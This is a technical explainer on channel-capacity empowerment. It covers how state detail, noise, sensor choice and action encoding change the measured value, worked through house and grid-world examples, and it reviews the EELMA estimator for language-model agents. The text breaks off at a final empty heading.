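# How state detail, noise and action encoding change channel-capacity empowerment

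## How channel capacity counts outcomes

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It treats the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the state of the world some steps later as the output. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information, in bits, that its actions could put into the later state. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment, and an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits.

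The idea dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* as a utility function that can be used for new tasks without being rewritten. A utility function scores situations by how much a system should prefer them, and a designer normally has to craft one for every machine and every job. Klyubin and colleagues suspected that living things use something more general. Natural selection works largely through death, which they thought was far too sparse a signal to shape behaviour in every situation an animal might meet, so a rule of thumb that works within one lifetime would be very useful. They noticed that the things animals and people strive for, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee or money for a person, all give them more options. Othello players had similarly found that the number of moves open to a player is a decent indicator of how well that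 player is doing.

Channel capacity depends on how many different results an agent's actions can produce, not just on how many actions it has. A companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result, which leaves it with no control. The count also depends on which differences are recorded. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if only the visible page is recorded, and different results if the hands are recorded too. Klyubin and colleagues counted two results as different if the agent's own sensor reads differently afterwards. Later work often uses the state of the world directly.

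Empowerment does not depend on the agent's goals. This made it attractive, since it can be applied to any body in any environment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with a measure built on goals and note that goals are completely absent from empowerment. Empowerment's inventors illustrate a consequence of this with a creature that lives in darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. If evolution selected for empowerment, the creature would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing in the dark does it any good.

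### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

An agent stands in the hall of a house with four rooms, two on each floor. Each of its four actions takes it to a different room. An observer sees only where it ends up.

Entropy is the observer's uncertainty before looking. For an outcome S′ whose values have probabilities p(s′),

H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′).

If all four rooms are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to find the agent: whether it is upstairs and whether it is on the left. If the agent goes to one room on half its trips, another on a quarter and each of the other two on an eighth, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because an observer who asks about the most likely room first needs fewer questions on average. If the agent always goes to the same room, the entropy is zero.

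Conditional entropy, H(S′|A), is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows which action A the agent took. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable provides about the other. It is the same in both directions, so knowing the action provides as much information about the room as knowing the room provides about the action. With four working doors, the action determines the room, so the conditional entropy of the room given the action is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the room.

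Mutual information depends on habit. An agent that visits the same room every day has a mutual information of zero, although it could go elsewhere tomorrow. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the best case over all possible habits:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S′),

where p(a) is any way of mixing the actions. That maximum is the channel capacity, and it depends only on the dynamics, that is, on the probabilities p(s′|a) with which each action leads to each outcome. It scores what the agent could do, whereas mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour is a separate quantity, which Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call effective empowerment. The best mixture is only a device for computing the score. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their review *Empowerment*, point out that an agent driven by empowerment does not itself behave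 according to that mixture; it heads for states where the score is high.

In most applications, A is a sequence of actions whose length is called the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues have the agent fix the whole sequence in advance, carry it out without feedback and read its sensor once at the end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what has happened so far and record the whole path instead of the endpoint. Neither change can lower the value. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, two steps allow 25 sequences but only 13 final cells, so recording the path instead of the final cell raises the value from 3.70 to 4.64 bits.

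### Clean outcomes and noisy ones

Without noise the calculation collapses into a count. Salge and colleagues derive it in two lines. If every action has exactly one outcome, H(S′|A) is zero, so empowerment is the largest entropy that the agent can give to S′. Entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange that by choosing one action for each outcome and mixing them evenly. The result is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of distinct reachable outcomes. Four rooms give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a builder bricked up one room, so that two of the actions led to the same place, the score would be log₂ 3, about 1.58. (In a continuous world without noise there is no end to the count, as a formula in *C-STEP* (2026) implies.)

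Because of the logarithm, going from 4 outcomes to 8 adds one bit of empowerment, and so does going from 400 to 800. Each new outcome therefore adds much less when the agent already has many.

Suppose that the door to the fourth room sticks half the time, leaving the agent in the third room. An observer who finds the agent in the third room can no longer be sure which action it chose. If the agent chooses its four actions with equal probability, it ends up in the first, second, third and fourth rooms with probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/8. The entropy of the room is 1.906 bits, and the uncertainty that remains given the action is 0.25 bits, so the mutual information is 1.656 bits.

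That is not yet the capacity. An even mixture is best for symmetric channels but, as TU Berlin's *Channel Capacity* warns, not in general, and this house is not symmetric. The agent could convey more by using the unreliable door less often. How much less is what the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works out. According to Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut proposed it independently in the 1970s. In the standard form that Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, set out, it runs like this:

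1. Start with a mixture that gives every action some probability. The even mixture is the usual choice. An action that starts at zero stays at zero for ever, so none may.
2. Compute how often each outcome occurs under the current mixture: q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a), summed over the actions.
3. Give each action a score, d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / q(s′)], summed over the outcomes. The score is high when the action leads to outcomes that are rare under the mixture as a whole.
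4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. (With natural logarithms in the score, the multiplier is e to the power d(a), and the two bases have to match.)
5. Compare the new mixture with the old. If the logarithm of the largest growth in any action's probability is below a chosen tolerance, stop: the mutual information is within that tolerance of the capacity. Otherwise go back to step 2.

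In the house with the sticking door, the even mixture gives the four actions scores of 2, 2, 1.42 and 1.21. One round of reweighting moves their probabilities from a quarter each to 0.308, 0.308, 0.206 and 0.178, and raises the mutual information from 1.656 to 1.699 bits. Further rounds change little, and the mixture settles at 4/13, 4/13, 3/13 and 2/13, which gives a capacity of log₂(13/4), or 1.700 bits. The third action also loses probability, even though its own door works, because failed attempts at the fourth action end in the same room.

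At the optimum all four actions score exactly 1.700. In general, according to Fasoulakis and colleagues, every action that the best mixture uses has a score equal to the capacity, and every action it leaves out scores no higher. Mutual information is also concave in the mixture, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum below the capacity, and no step lowers the mutual information.

Raising 2 to the power 1.700 converts the capacity back into a number of rooms, 3.25, so the house with the sticking door is equivalent to 3.25 choices without errors. This equivalence applies to long runs of repeated use, in which suitable coding can remove the errors. An agent that goes through the door once gets no such benefit. In the deterministic house, the count is the same for single and repeated use because there are no errors.

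The algorithm requires a lot of computation. Each round visits every combination of action sequence and outcome, and five actions over ten steps already make 9.8 million sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) calls the exact calculation quickly infeasible for longer horizons. Pinto and Ribeiro, who study a channel that randomly deletes bits, reached inputs of 31 bits by using graphics processors and shortcuts specific to that channel. There are somewhat more 31-bit inputs than thirteen-step sequences of five actions. Many applications therefore estimate empowerment instead of computing it exactly, and the estimate can be wrong. A better algorithm can fix that error, but it can't fix a poor list of recorded outcomes, which can make even an exact capacity a poor guide to anything one cares about.

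### Four rules for changing what is recorded

Four properties of capacity answer most questions about what happens when somebody alters the record, and all of them follow from the definitions above.

Capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of recorded outcomes. Mutual information equals the entropy of the action sequences minus a nonnegative term, and also the entropy of the outcomes minus another nonnegative term, so it cannot exceed either entropy. Each entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible values. For a horizon of n steps, the limit set by the action sequences is n times the logarithm of the number of actions.

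An experiment in the original paper illustrates both ceilings. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on a grid with a signal source in the middle. At each of four steps, the agent could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, which gives 625 action sequences (9.29 bits) but only 41 reachable cells (5.36 bits). An evolutionary search then designed the agent's sensor, a set of up to 20 sampling points that reported which point had the strongest signal. With at most 20 possible readings, the sensor could yield no more than log₂ 20, or 4.322 bits. The search reached this ceiling when the agent started at the source or ten cells to one side of it. In both places, the winning layouts varied from run to run because all layouts that reached the ceiling scored the same.

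They also reversed the experiment, fixing a sensor with 16 readings and evolving the set of moves. Near the source, four moves were enough to reach the full 4 bits. At the more distant starting points, the agent reached only 2.807 bits (log₂ 7) because it could not travel far enough in four steps to change the bearing of the source much. When they allowed longer jumps, all six starting points reached 4 bits, so the measure no longer distinguished between them.

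Coarse-graining, the merging of recorded outcomes into fewer classes, cannot raise capacity. This follows from the data-processing inequality. The coarse record is a function of the fine one, so it contains no information about the action that the fine record lacks. For any mixture of actions, the mutual information between action and record is therefore at least as high for the fine record as for the coarse one. Capacity is the maximum of this mutual information over all mixtures, so the fine record's capacity is also at least as high. Refinement, the splitting of outcomes into more classes, can therefore raise capacity or leave it unchanged.

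If the observer of the four-room house records only the floor, two outcomes remain and the agent's empowerment drops from 2 bits to 1, even though the agent can still do everything it could before. With the sticking door, empowerment drops from 1.700 bits to 1. The noise no longer affects the result, because a failed attempt to reach the fourth room still ends on the same floor. So a coarser record reduces empowerment least when the outcomes it merges were already hard to tell apart.

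Merging outcomes loses no information about the agent's action when their relative probabilities are the same under every action, because telling them apart would not help anyone guess what the agent did. Radio engineers rely on this. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* contrasts a matched filter, which keeps everything a noisy signal reveals about the message, with too coarse an analogue-to-digital converter, which loses information that no later stage can recover.

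Uncontrolled detail leaves capacity unchanged. Suppose that the observer records, along with the room, the pattern of dust on the floor, and that this pattern takes one of 1,000 forms at random whatever the agent does. There are now 4,000 possible outcomes, and the ceiling on the outcome side has risen to almost 12 bits. Empowerment is still 2. The entropy of the outcome has grown by log₂ 1,000, about 9.97 bits, but so has the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and the subtraction cancels them. In symbols, for a detail U,

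I(A;S′,U) = I(A;S′) + I(A;U|S′),

and the last term is zero when U is independent of the action given the rest of the outcome. The cancellation holds for every mixture of actions, hence for the best one too.

The condition "given the rest of the outcome" matters because a detail can be random and still fail to meet it. Suppose the sticking door sticks on damp days, which are half of all days, and the agent chooses its action without checking the weather. The agent cannot influence the weather, yet recording the weather along with the room raises capacity from 1.70 to 1.77 bits. An agent found in the third room on a dry day must have meant to go there, but on a damp day it may have been aiming for the fourth. The weather alone gives no information about the action, but it helps the observer infer the action from the room. Dust would not help, even if it lay thicker upstairs, because anyone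 who knows the room already knows the floor.

Empowerment adds across independent controllable details. A controllable detail is any recorded feature that the agent's actions can set, whether or not anyone cares about it. If the house also has a dial with eight settings, and the agent can turn it to any setting by remote control while walking to any room, the agent has 32 combined actions with 32 distinct outcomes. Its empowerment is then log₂ 32 = 5 bits: 2 for the room and 3 for the dial. The sum also holds with noise, provided that one part of the action affects only the room, the other part affects only the dial, and the random disturbances are independent. According to the course notes *Tensorization*, the capacities of such a pair of channels add, and the best input is found by choosing the two parts independently, each with its own best mixture.

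"Independent" means that the agent's choices, as well as their effects, don't limit each other. If the dial were fixed to the wall of the hall, and the agent only had time to either walk to a room or stay and turn the dial, there would be 4 + 8 = 12 outcomes and 3.58 bits.

Dust adds nothing and the dial adds three bits, although the residents may have no more use for the dial than for the dust. The formula counts whatever the agent can set, whether or not it matters, so ten light switches that the agent could set as freely as the dial would add ten bits, five times the contribution of the rooms. Whether this is a defect depends on what the agent will later have to do. Ji and colleagues prove, for finite state spaces, that a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it learns of later, if that reward comes from a distribution that favours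 no direction over another. If the distribution does favour some directions, the guarantee fails, and a highly empowered state can offer no adaptation. Roughly, it makes sense to count the dial's three bits if the later task is as likely to involve dials as rooms, but those bits don't help with tasks that involve only the rooms.

### What to ask when the record changes

Agents and designers use empowerment to make comparisons, so a shift that is the same everywhere doesn't affect where the agent goes. Two more starting points in the house help show this. From the ground-floor corridor, the agent can reach three locations: either ground-floor room, or the corridor itself if it stays put. From the lift, it can reach one room upstairs and one downstairs. The dial is now inside the lift, where the agent can set it freely while riding, and it can't be reached from anywhere else.

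| Starting point | Location recorded | Only the floor recorded | Location and dust | Location and the dial in the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Corridor | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Lift | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 bits |

The four rules usually show which way the empowerment value will move without any calculation, but the ranking of states needs a separate check. Recording only the floor never raises an entry, as the data-processing inequality requires, but it reverses the order of the corridor and the lift, because the corridor's three locations are all on one floor. The dust changes no entry. The dial changes only the lift's entry, which moves the lift from last on the plain record to first. If the dial had been equally accessible from all three places, it would have added three bits to each entry and left the order unchanged.

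Klyubin and colleagues distinguish between an agent that increases its empowerment by moving to places where it is higher and one that does so by altering its own sensors and actuators. In the house, an agent that maximises empowerment by moving goes to the hall when the plain record is used, and to the lift when the record includes the dial. An agent that can alter its own equipment can stay where it is and fit itself with more dials, and sensors to read them.

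## A grid world with a box: what the sensors record

One of the two experiments in Klyubin and colleagues' *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* shows how much empowerment depends on what the sensors record. An agent lives on an endless square grid. At each step it can move one cell left, right, forward or back, or do nothing, and its sensor reports its position. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. On an empty grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 cells in five steps. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

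Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's. An agent that walks into a fixed box stays where it is, while one that walks into a pushable box moves into the box's cell and pushes the box one cell further. For each of the four combinations, they computed the five-step empowerment of the cells around the box.

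| | Sensor reports the agent's position | Sensor reports the agent's and the box's positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, the same map |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

The fixed box lowers empowerment because it blocks the agent's movement. A value of 5.86 bits corresponds to 58 reachable cells, three fewer than without the box. An agent right beside the box cannot enter the box's cell, and walking around it to the cells beyond in the same row takes two extra steps, which puts the cells four and five places away out of reach. A sensor for the box doesn't help, since the box never moves and the sensor's reading never changes.

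The pushable box does not block the agent. An agent that cannot sense the box can reach the same 61 cells as it could without one, and its empowerment map stays flat. When the sensors also record the box's position, two routes to the same cell can count as different outcomes because they leave the box in different places. Empowerment then peaks at 7.79 bits, where the agent can produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's.

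Klyubin and colleagues printed only the five-step maps, but a two-step version is small enough to count by hand. Suppose the agent stands immediately to the left of the box. It can reach 13 cells in two steps. If it goes right and then forward, it pushes the box. If it goes forward and then right, it ends in the same cell without moving the box. The order matters in the same way for right and back. The agent can also step right and return, which brings it back to its starting cell but leaves the box one cell further away. If the sensors record the box's position as well as the agent's, these three extra outcomes bring the total to 16 and raise the agent's empowerment from 3.70 to 4 bits. If the box were fixed, the agent could reach only 11 cells, and its empowerment would be 3.46 bits.

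An agent far from the box has 3.70 bits of empowerment in every case. The cell beside the box therefore has lower empowerment than open space if the box is fixed, higher if the agent can push and sense it, and the same if the agent can push it without sensing it. Making the box pushable changes the physics, while letting the agent sense a pushable box changes only what the agent records. Salge and colleagues note in their review that the extra sensor doesn't let the agent create more states of the world, but only distinguish states that already existed.

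An agent that moves to wherever empowerment is highest will approach the pushable box if its sensor reports the box, and otherwise has no reason to go anywhere. More than five cells from the box, however, every map is flat at 5.93 bits, so the agent has no sign that there is a box.

### Maps that go flat

A flat map is a problem for any agent that steers by empowerment, and it can result from a short horizon as well as from what the sensors record. In their other experiment, Klyubin and colleagues built a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them, and gave the agent a sensor for its position. With one step, empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits, or from two reachable cells to five. This horizon is too short to reveal much. As Salge and colleagues note, an agent locked in a room whose walls are just over one step away would score the same as an agent in an open field. With five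 steps the range is 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 cells, and with ten steps it is 4.50 to 6.41 bits. At ten steps the map is useful for understanding the maze as a whole, since cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all the others.

Lengthening the horizon further destroys this information. Salge and colleagues consider a horizon of 100 steps. No two cells in a connected maze of 100 cells are more than 99 steps apart, so the agent can reach every cell from any other. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, in every cell, from dead ends to central junctions. This is the maximum, because the agent can already reach every outcome, as could the agent with long jumps and a sensor with 16 readings.

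Sensors can also record so much detail that every action sequence has a distinct outcome. Empowerment is then at its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of action sequences, according to *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012). If this happens in every state, all states have the same empowerment, a condition called saturation. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. Each action sequence then produces a different sensor reading, whatever its effect on the world.

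The papers give no figures for this agent, but we can calculate them from the five-step grid. The illustrative calculation below compares three starting points: open space, a corner where two long walls meet, and a cell with walls on all four sides. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

| What the sensor reports | Open space | Corner | Sealed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, in whole cells | 61 outcomes, 5.93 bits | 21 outcomes, 4.39 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
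| Position, in millimetres | 61 outcomes, 5.93 bits | 21 outcomes, 4.39 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
| Position and the last action | 205 outcomes, 7.68 bits | 67 outcomes, 6.07 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |
| Position and every action | 3,125 outcomes, 11.61 bits | 3,125 outcomes, 11.61 bits | 3,125 outcomes, 11.61 bits |

Recording position in millimetres does not change empowerment here because the agent moves by whole cells. If a cell is 10 centimetres wide, the 61 cells contain 610,000 one-millimetre squares, but the agent can reach only 61 of them. A more precise sensor raises empowerment only if the agent's actions affect the extra detail it records. This would happen if the agent slipped by a random millimetre or two on each move. An agent that had gone out and come back would then tend to be further off-centre than one that had stayed put, and the finer reading would help to distinguish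 the two sequences.

Logging every action has a much larger effect. It adds 5.68 bits in open space and the full 11.61 bits in the sealed cell, where the agent can do nothing, so the measure no longer distinguishes an agent that can move freely from one that is trapped. Noise wouldn't restore the distinction, because even if the floor were so slippery that the agent ended up in a random cell, the log would still record which actions it chose. The agent's empowerment would still be 11.61 bits.

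Too much detail can therefore inflate the values and flatten the ranking, but the row for the last action shows that the first can happen without the second. Recording that one action adds at least 1.67 bits to every entry, but open space still scores higher than the corner, by 1.61 bits instead of 1.54. An agent that follows the map would behave much as before. The ranking disappears only when the log is complete. A high value is no evidence that a record is a good one, since the complete log has the highest values in the table and is the only record that is useless for deciding where to go.

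The problem gets worse if the agent or its designer can choose the sensors, because the quickest way to reach the ceiling is to install a log and stay put. Klyubin and colleagues' evolutionary search could not find this solution because it considered only sensors that compare signal strengths. Its small penalty on complexity would not have ruled out a log. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) sets this penalty at 0.001 for each sampling point, with one point per possible reading. A log of four actions has 625 possible readings, so it would incur a penalty of 0.625 bits and yield 9.29 bits. The best sensor the search found yielded 4.32 bits.

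### Relative to a body

Klyubin and colleagues answered the charge that the record is arbitrary by counting only what the agent's own sensors report, not what an observer with a "god's eye view" would see. A neurosurgeon, they wrote, may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, so they don't count it. They took the approach from the psychologist James Gibson, who described places by what an animal can perceive and do there.

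On this account, the two maps of the pushable box belong to two different agents, so they don't contradict each other. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes the blind agent as a robot that cannot perceive its own pushing. It could hardly use an ability it cannot notice. The approach also means nobody outside the agent has to decide what its states mean, which Klyubin and colleagues considered the measure's greatest power.

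This is a good defence for animals, because their sensors evolved. Eyes and ears use energy, and a lineage that gains nothing from them tends to lose them. Simulations can imitate this pressure by penalising each sensor. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* reports that some sensors then reliably disappear, while others provide enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty.

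The appeal to embodiment is a weaker defence against the log, because it gives no reason to leave the agent's memory out of the record. Klyubin and colleagues allow the record to include memory, and an agent that remembers everything it did carries a complete log inside its body. Real animals avoid this problem because they forget and their senses are limited. Salge and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They call the flat map the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who had to act through less powerful figures in the Trojan War, and they argue that an agent needs limits on both sensing and acting. In 2013, how tight those limits should be was an open research question.

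Even with a real robot, the experimenter has to choose the resolution of its sensors and actuators. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues say that empowerment follows in the same way for any system once one has fixed the agent, its sensors and actuators, "as well as their resolution", and the horizon. In their experiment with an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, the robot lay on a desk, tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it with an infrared sensor. Klyubin and colleagues divided the angles and the distances into 2 to 15 bins each and computed empowerment for every combination. One recording of 1,000 actions gave values from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on the number of bins.

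Some of this spread comes from the small number of readings rather than from capacity itself. Fifteen bins for each variable give 225 combinations of angle and distance, with fewer than five readings per combination on average. Estimates of mutual information from so little data tend to be too high.

When an outside designer picks an agent's sensors, that choice can act as a goal. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* gives an example in which the agent uses all its sensors to work out where it is, but computes empowerment from its future location alone, so only where it could go counts. Salge and colleagues recommend selecting a location sensor when a designer wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location. This may be sensible, but it gives up part of empowerment's appeal, because the designer is again deciding what matters. Software without a body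 has no default sensors, and Salge and colleagues say that it would need some substitute for embodiment, with a clear interface between the agent and its world.

The problem is greater when a robot computes somebody else's empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that a robot should protect people by keeping their empowerment high. In one of its simulations, a laser bars a person's way, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it. To compute this value, the robot needs a model of what the person can do and how the person perceives the world, which Salge and Polani admit is not a trivial problem. The calculation uses the robot's model of the person's senses rather than the senses themselves.

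Suppose a person stands near the pushable box and a robot considers carrying it away. If the robot's model of the person's senses includes the box, removing it could reduce the person's empowerment by up to 1.86 bits, so the robot has a reason to leave it alone. If the model mistakenly includes only the person's own position, the calculated loss is zero, and the robot can take the box without lowering its score. If the model includes too much, the robot could raise its score by giving the person controls whose effects the person never notices. Even a perfect model of the senses would not be enough, because people also notice many things they don't want to control.

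## A text game with paraphrased states: many descriptions of one state

A grid-world sensor gives the same reading whenever the agent stands in the same cell, but a text game can describe the same state in different words. "Agent location: (2, 3)" and "the agent sits comfortably at location (2, 3)" describe the same situation, but a program that compares strings counts them as different outcomes. This matters for language-model agents, which read a description of their surroundings, write an action and then read a new description.

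In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how rewording state descriptions affects measured empowerment. They wanted to assess these agents without writing a benchmark of goals. Their method, EELMA, estimates how much information an agent's current action provides about the state a random number of steps later. This is on-policy mutual information, which depends on the agent's behavior and cannot exceed the channel capacity. In one grid world, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when they stopped instructing the model to reason before acting, although the rules of the game had not changed.

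They checked EELMA on two games small enough to analyse by other means. In the first, the agent starts in the corner of a 5-by-5 grid and has to reach a random square. In one version fixed boxes enclose the agent, in another they leave a route open, and in a third the enclosing boxes can move. The second game is the Tower of Hanoi with four disks on three rods, which has 81 configurations. GPT-4o-mini played the grid world and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, for a total of 800 recorded games. The score was very low when the agent could only move back and forth between two squares, higher when it had an open route, and higher still when the boxes could move, much as the pushable box raised the score for an agent that could sense it.

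For comparison, Song and colleagues counted which actions the agent took in each state and which states followed, turned the counts into frequencies and used these to calculate mutual information. EELMA's scores for individual states correlated strongly with the resulting values. Song and colleagues call these values ground truth, but they are also estimates from a limited number of games.

They then had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite the states in varied English. For the grid world, they told it to be "maximally creative and unique" without changing the coordinates. The table gives each game's average score and typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the fixed-format counts across states), both in bits.

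| Method | Grid world, average | Grid world, error | Hanoi, average | Hanoi, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed format | 0.134 | benchmark | 0.295 | benchmark |
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| Counting, paraphrased | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

In the grid world, paraphrasing reduced the counted value by more than nine-tenths but hardly affected EELMA. In Hanoi, EELMA's average under paraphrase is 0.270 bits below the benchmark, yet its root-mean-square error is only 0.127 bits. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the size of the average error over the same states with the same weights, so the two figures must come from different averages or different runs, or one of them is wrong. Song and colleagues present the small error as evidence of robustness, but in an appendix they say that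 EELMA "degrades substantially in Hanoi".

They suspect that some rewritten descriptions no longer matched the configuration. One of their examples lists the disks on a rod as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". If the rewriting garbles a state, the record really does contain less information about the action.

### Why counting fails when capacity hasn't changed

A faithful paraphrase does not change capacity. The rewriting model receives only the state, so once the state is known, the wording carries no further information about the action. It is uncontrolled detail, like the dust in the four-room house. With unlimited data, counting strings would give the same capacity as counting states.

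With limited data, the estimated mutual information comes out positive even when an agent's actions have no effect and the true value is zero. In any finite record, some descriptions will happen to follow "left" more often than "right", and the formula counts this chance difference as influence. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that noise in the estimated probabilities produces a positive result because mutual information can't go below zero to compensate.

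The size of the error follows from how entropy behaves in small samples. An entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average, by roughly (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for k possible values and N samples. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, and the second of them, the entropy of the outcome given the action, suffers more because the samples have to be divided among the actions. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* gives the same reason for the upward bias in its own estimates. If each of |A| actions can lead to each of |S| outcomes, the difference between the two errors is

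bias ≈ (|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 4 actions, 9 states and 10,000 samples from one starting state, the bias is negligible, at about 0.002 bits. If each state has 100 descriptions, there are 900 strings and the bias is about 0.19 bits, which is more than the average value in Song and colleagues' grid world. The formula is a first approximation and fails when data are scarce. With 1,000 samples it gives 1.95 bits, whereas a direct calculation for equally likely actions and strings gives about 1.36 bits, even though the agent has no influence.

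Neuroscientists have long faced this problem when they estimate, from a limited number of trials, how much information a cell's firing carries about a stimulus. In a simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, plain counting needed about 100 trials of each stimulus per possible response to be accurate, while bias-corrected estimates needed about three. If the same ratios held for 4 actions and 900 strings, counting would need 360,000 samples from every starting state, and a corrected estimate would need 10,800.

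By this reasoning, counting paraphrased states should give values that are too high, but Song and colleagues' counts came out far too low. This is probably because paraphrase split the starting states as well as the outcomes, whereas the bias formula assumes that the starting state is recognised each time it recurs. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among four actions. If the starting state is recognised but every later description is unique, each later description appears to identify the action before it, and counting gives about 2 bits even if the agent is locked in. If every starting description is unique too, each has only one action and one outcome on record. Knowing the action then can't reduce uncertainty about the outcome, so counting gives exactly zero, even for an agent with complete control.

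Data between these extremes can make the estimate too high or too low. If each starting description occurred twice and the later descriptions were all different, counting would give 0.75 bits on average, whatever the agent's real influence. So an observer can't correct the counts by subtracting an expected bias without first working out which descriptions refer to the same state.

### The embedding decides which descriptions belong together

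EELMA avoids comparing strings directly. It works in four steps:

1. From the recorded games, it samples a description of the current state, the agent's action and a description of a later state.
2. A pretrained text-embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network compresses the list.
3. Further networks learn to pick the true later state out of a batch, in which the wrong answers come from other games. They learn to do this in two ways, once from the current state and the action, and once from the current state alone. The training loss is InfoNCE, a standard loss for tasks of this kind, which is low when the true answer scores well above the wrong ones.
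4. After training, the first score approximates log [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state)], and the second approximates log [P(later state | state) / P(later state)], each up to a constant. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over the games gives the mutual information between action and later state, provided that the constants cancel.

The embedding is a learned coarse-graining. Ideally, it would merge all 100 descriptions of each state and nothing else, reducing 900 strings to 9 states without losing information about the action. Merging different states would remove real information, and keeping paraphrases apart would bring back the problem of sparse data. Training encourages the ideal grouping, because random wording doesn't help identify the later state, but doesn't guarantee it.

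The results depend on the choice of embedding model. On the paraphrased grid world, the typical error was 0.034 bits with MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.054 bits with the somewhat larger E5-Small-v2. Keeping E5-Small-v2 entirely frozen raised the error to 0.107 bits, and when Song and colleagues retrained its last two layers or the whole model, training collapsed. These differences are large for a quantity that averages 0.134 bits. Swapping the text encoder can therefore change an agent's measured control even when the agent and the game stay the same.

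According to Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, the InfoNCE bound on mutual information is log N minus the loss, where N is the number of candidates to choose from. The bound therefore can't exceed log N, which is 8 bits for EELMA's batches of 256 and well above anything in the two games. The choice of wrong answers is a more serious concern than this ceiling. In Belikov's example from a strategy game, the current frame shows a base with five workers, and the true later frame shows nearly the same scene. If the wrong answers show other parts of the map, the network can reject them without using the action. The loss then approaches zero and learning stops. Belikov argues that to measure the effect of an action, the wrong answers should be states that other actions would have led to from the same starting point.

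EELMA's wrong answers also come from other trajectories. Subtracting its second score is meant to remove whatever the current state alone predicts, but if the networks have learned little about the action, the two scores will be almost equal and their difference will be mostly noise. The difference between two lower bounds is also not a lower bound, so the result can be too high or too low. In the fixed-format games, EELMA's estimates were slightly higher than the count-based ones in the grid world and lower in the Tower of Hanoi. Count-based estimates tend to be too high when data are sparse, which may explain part of the Hanoi gap.

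Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. In a test where an agent had to find a username and password and log in to an imitation shopping site, typing an invalid password received an average score of −0.112 bits, although true mutual information cannot be negative. They attribute such values to finite samples or approximation error, and advise caution wherever sampling bias is a concern or all the models perform very badly. Websites provide no reliable counts for comparison, so they compared EELMA's scores with how well the agents did their tasks. The rank correlation was 0.39 across 16 combinations of model and site. For simpler measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

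### When the agent chooses the words

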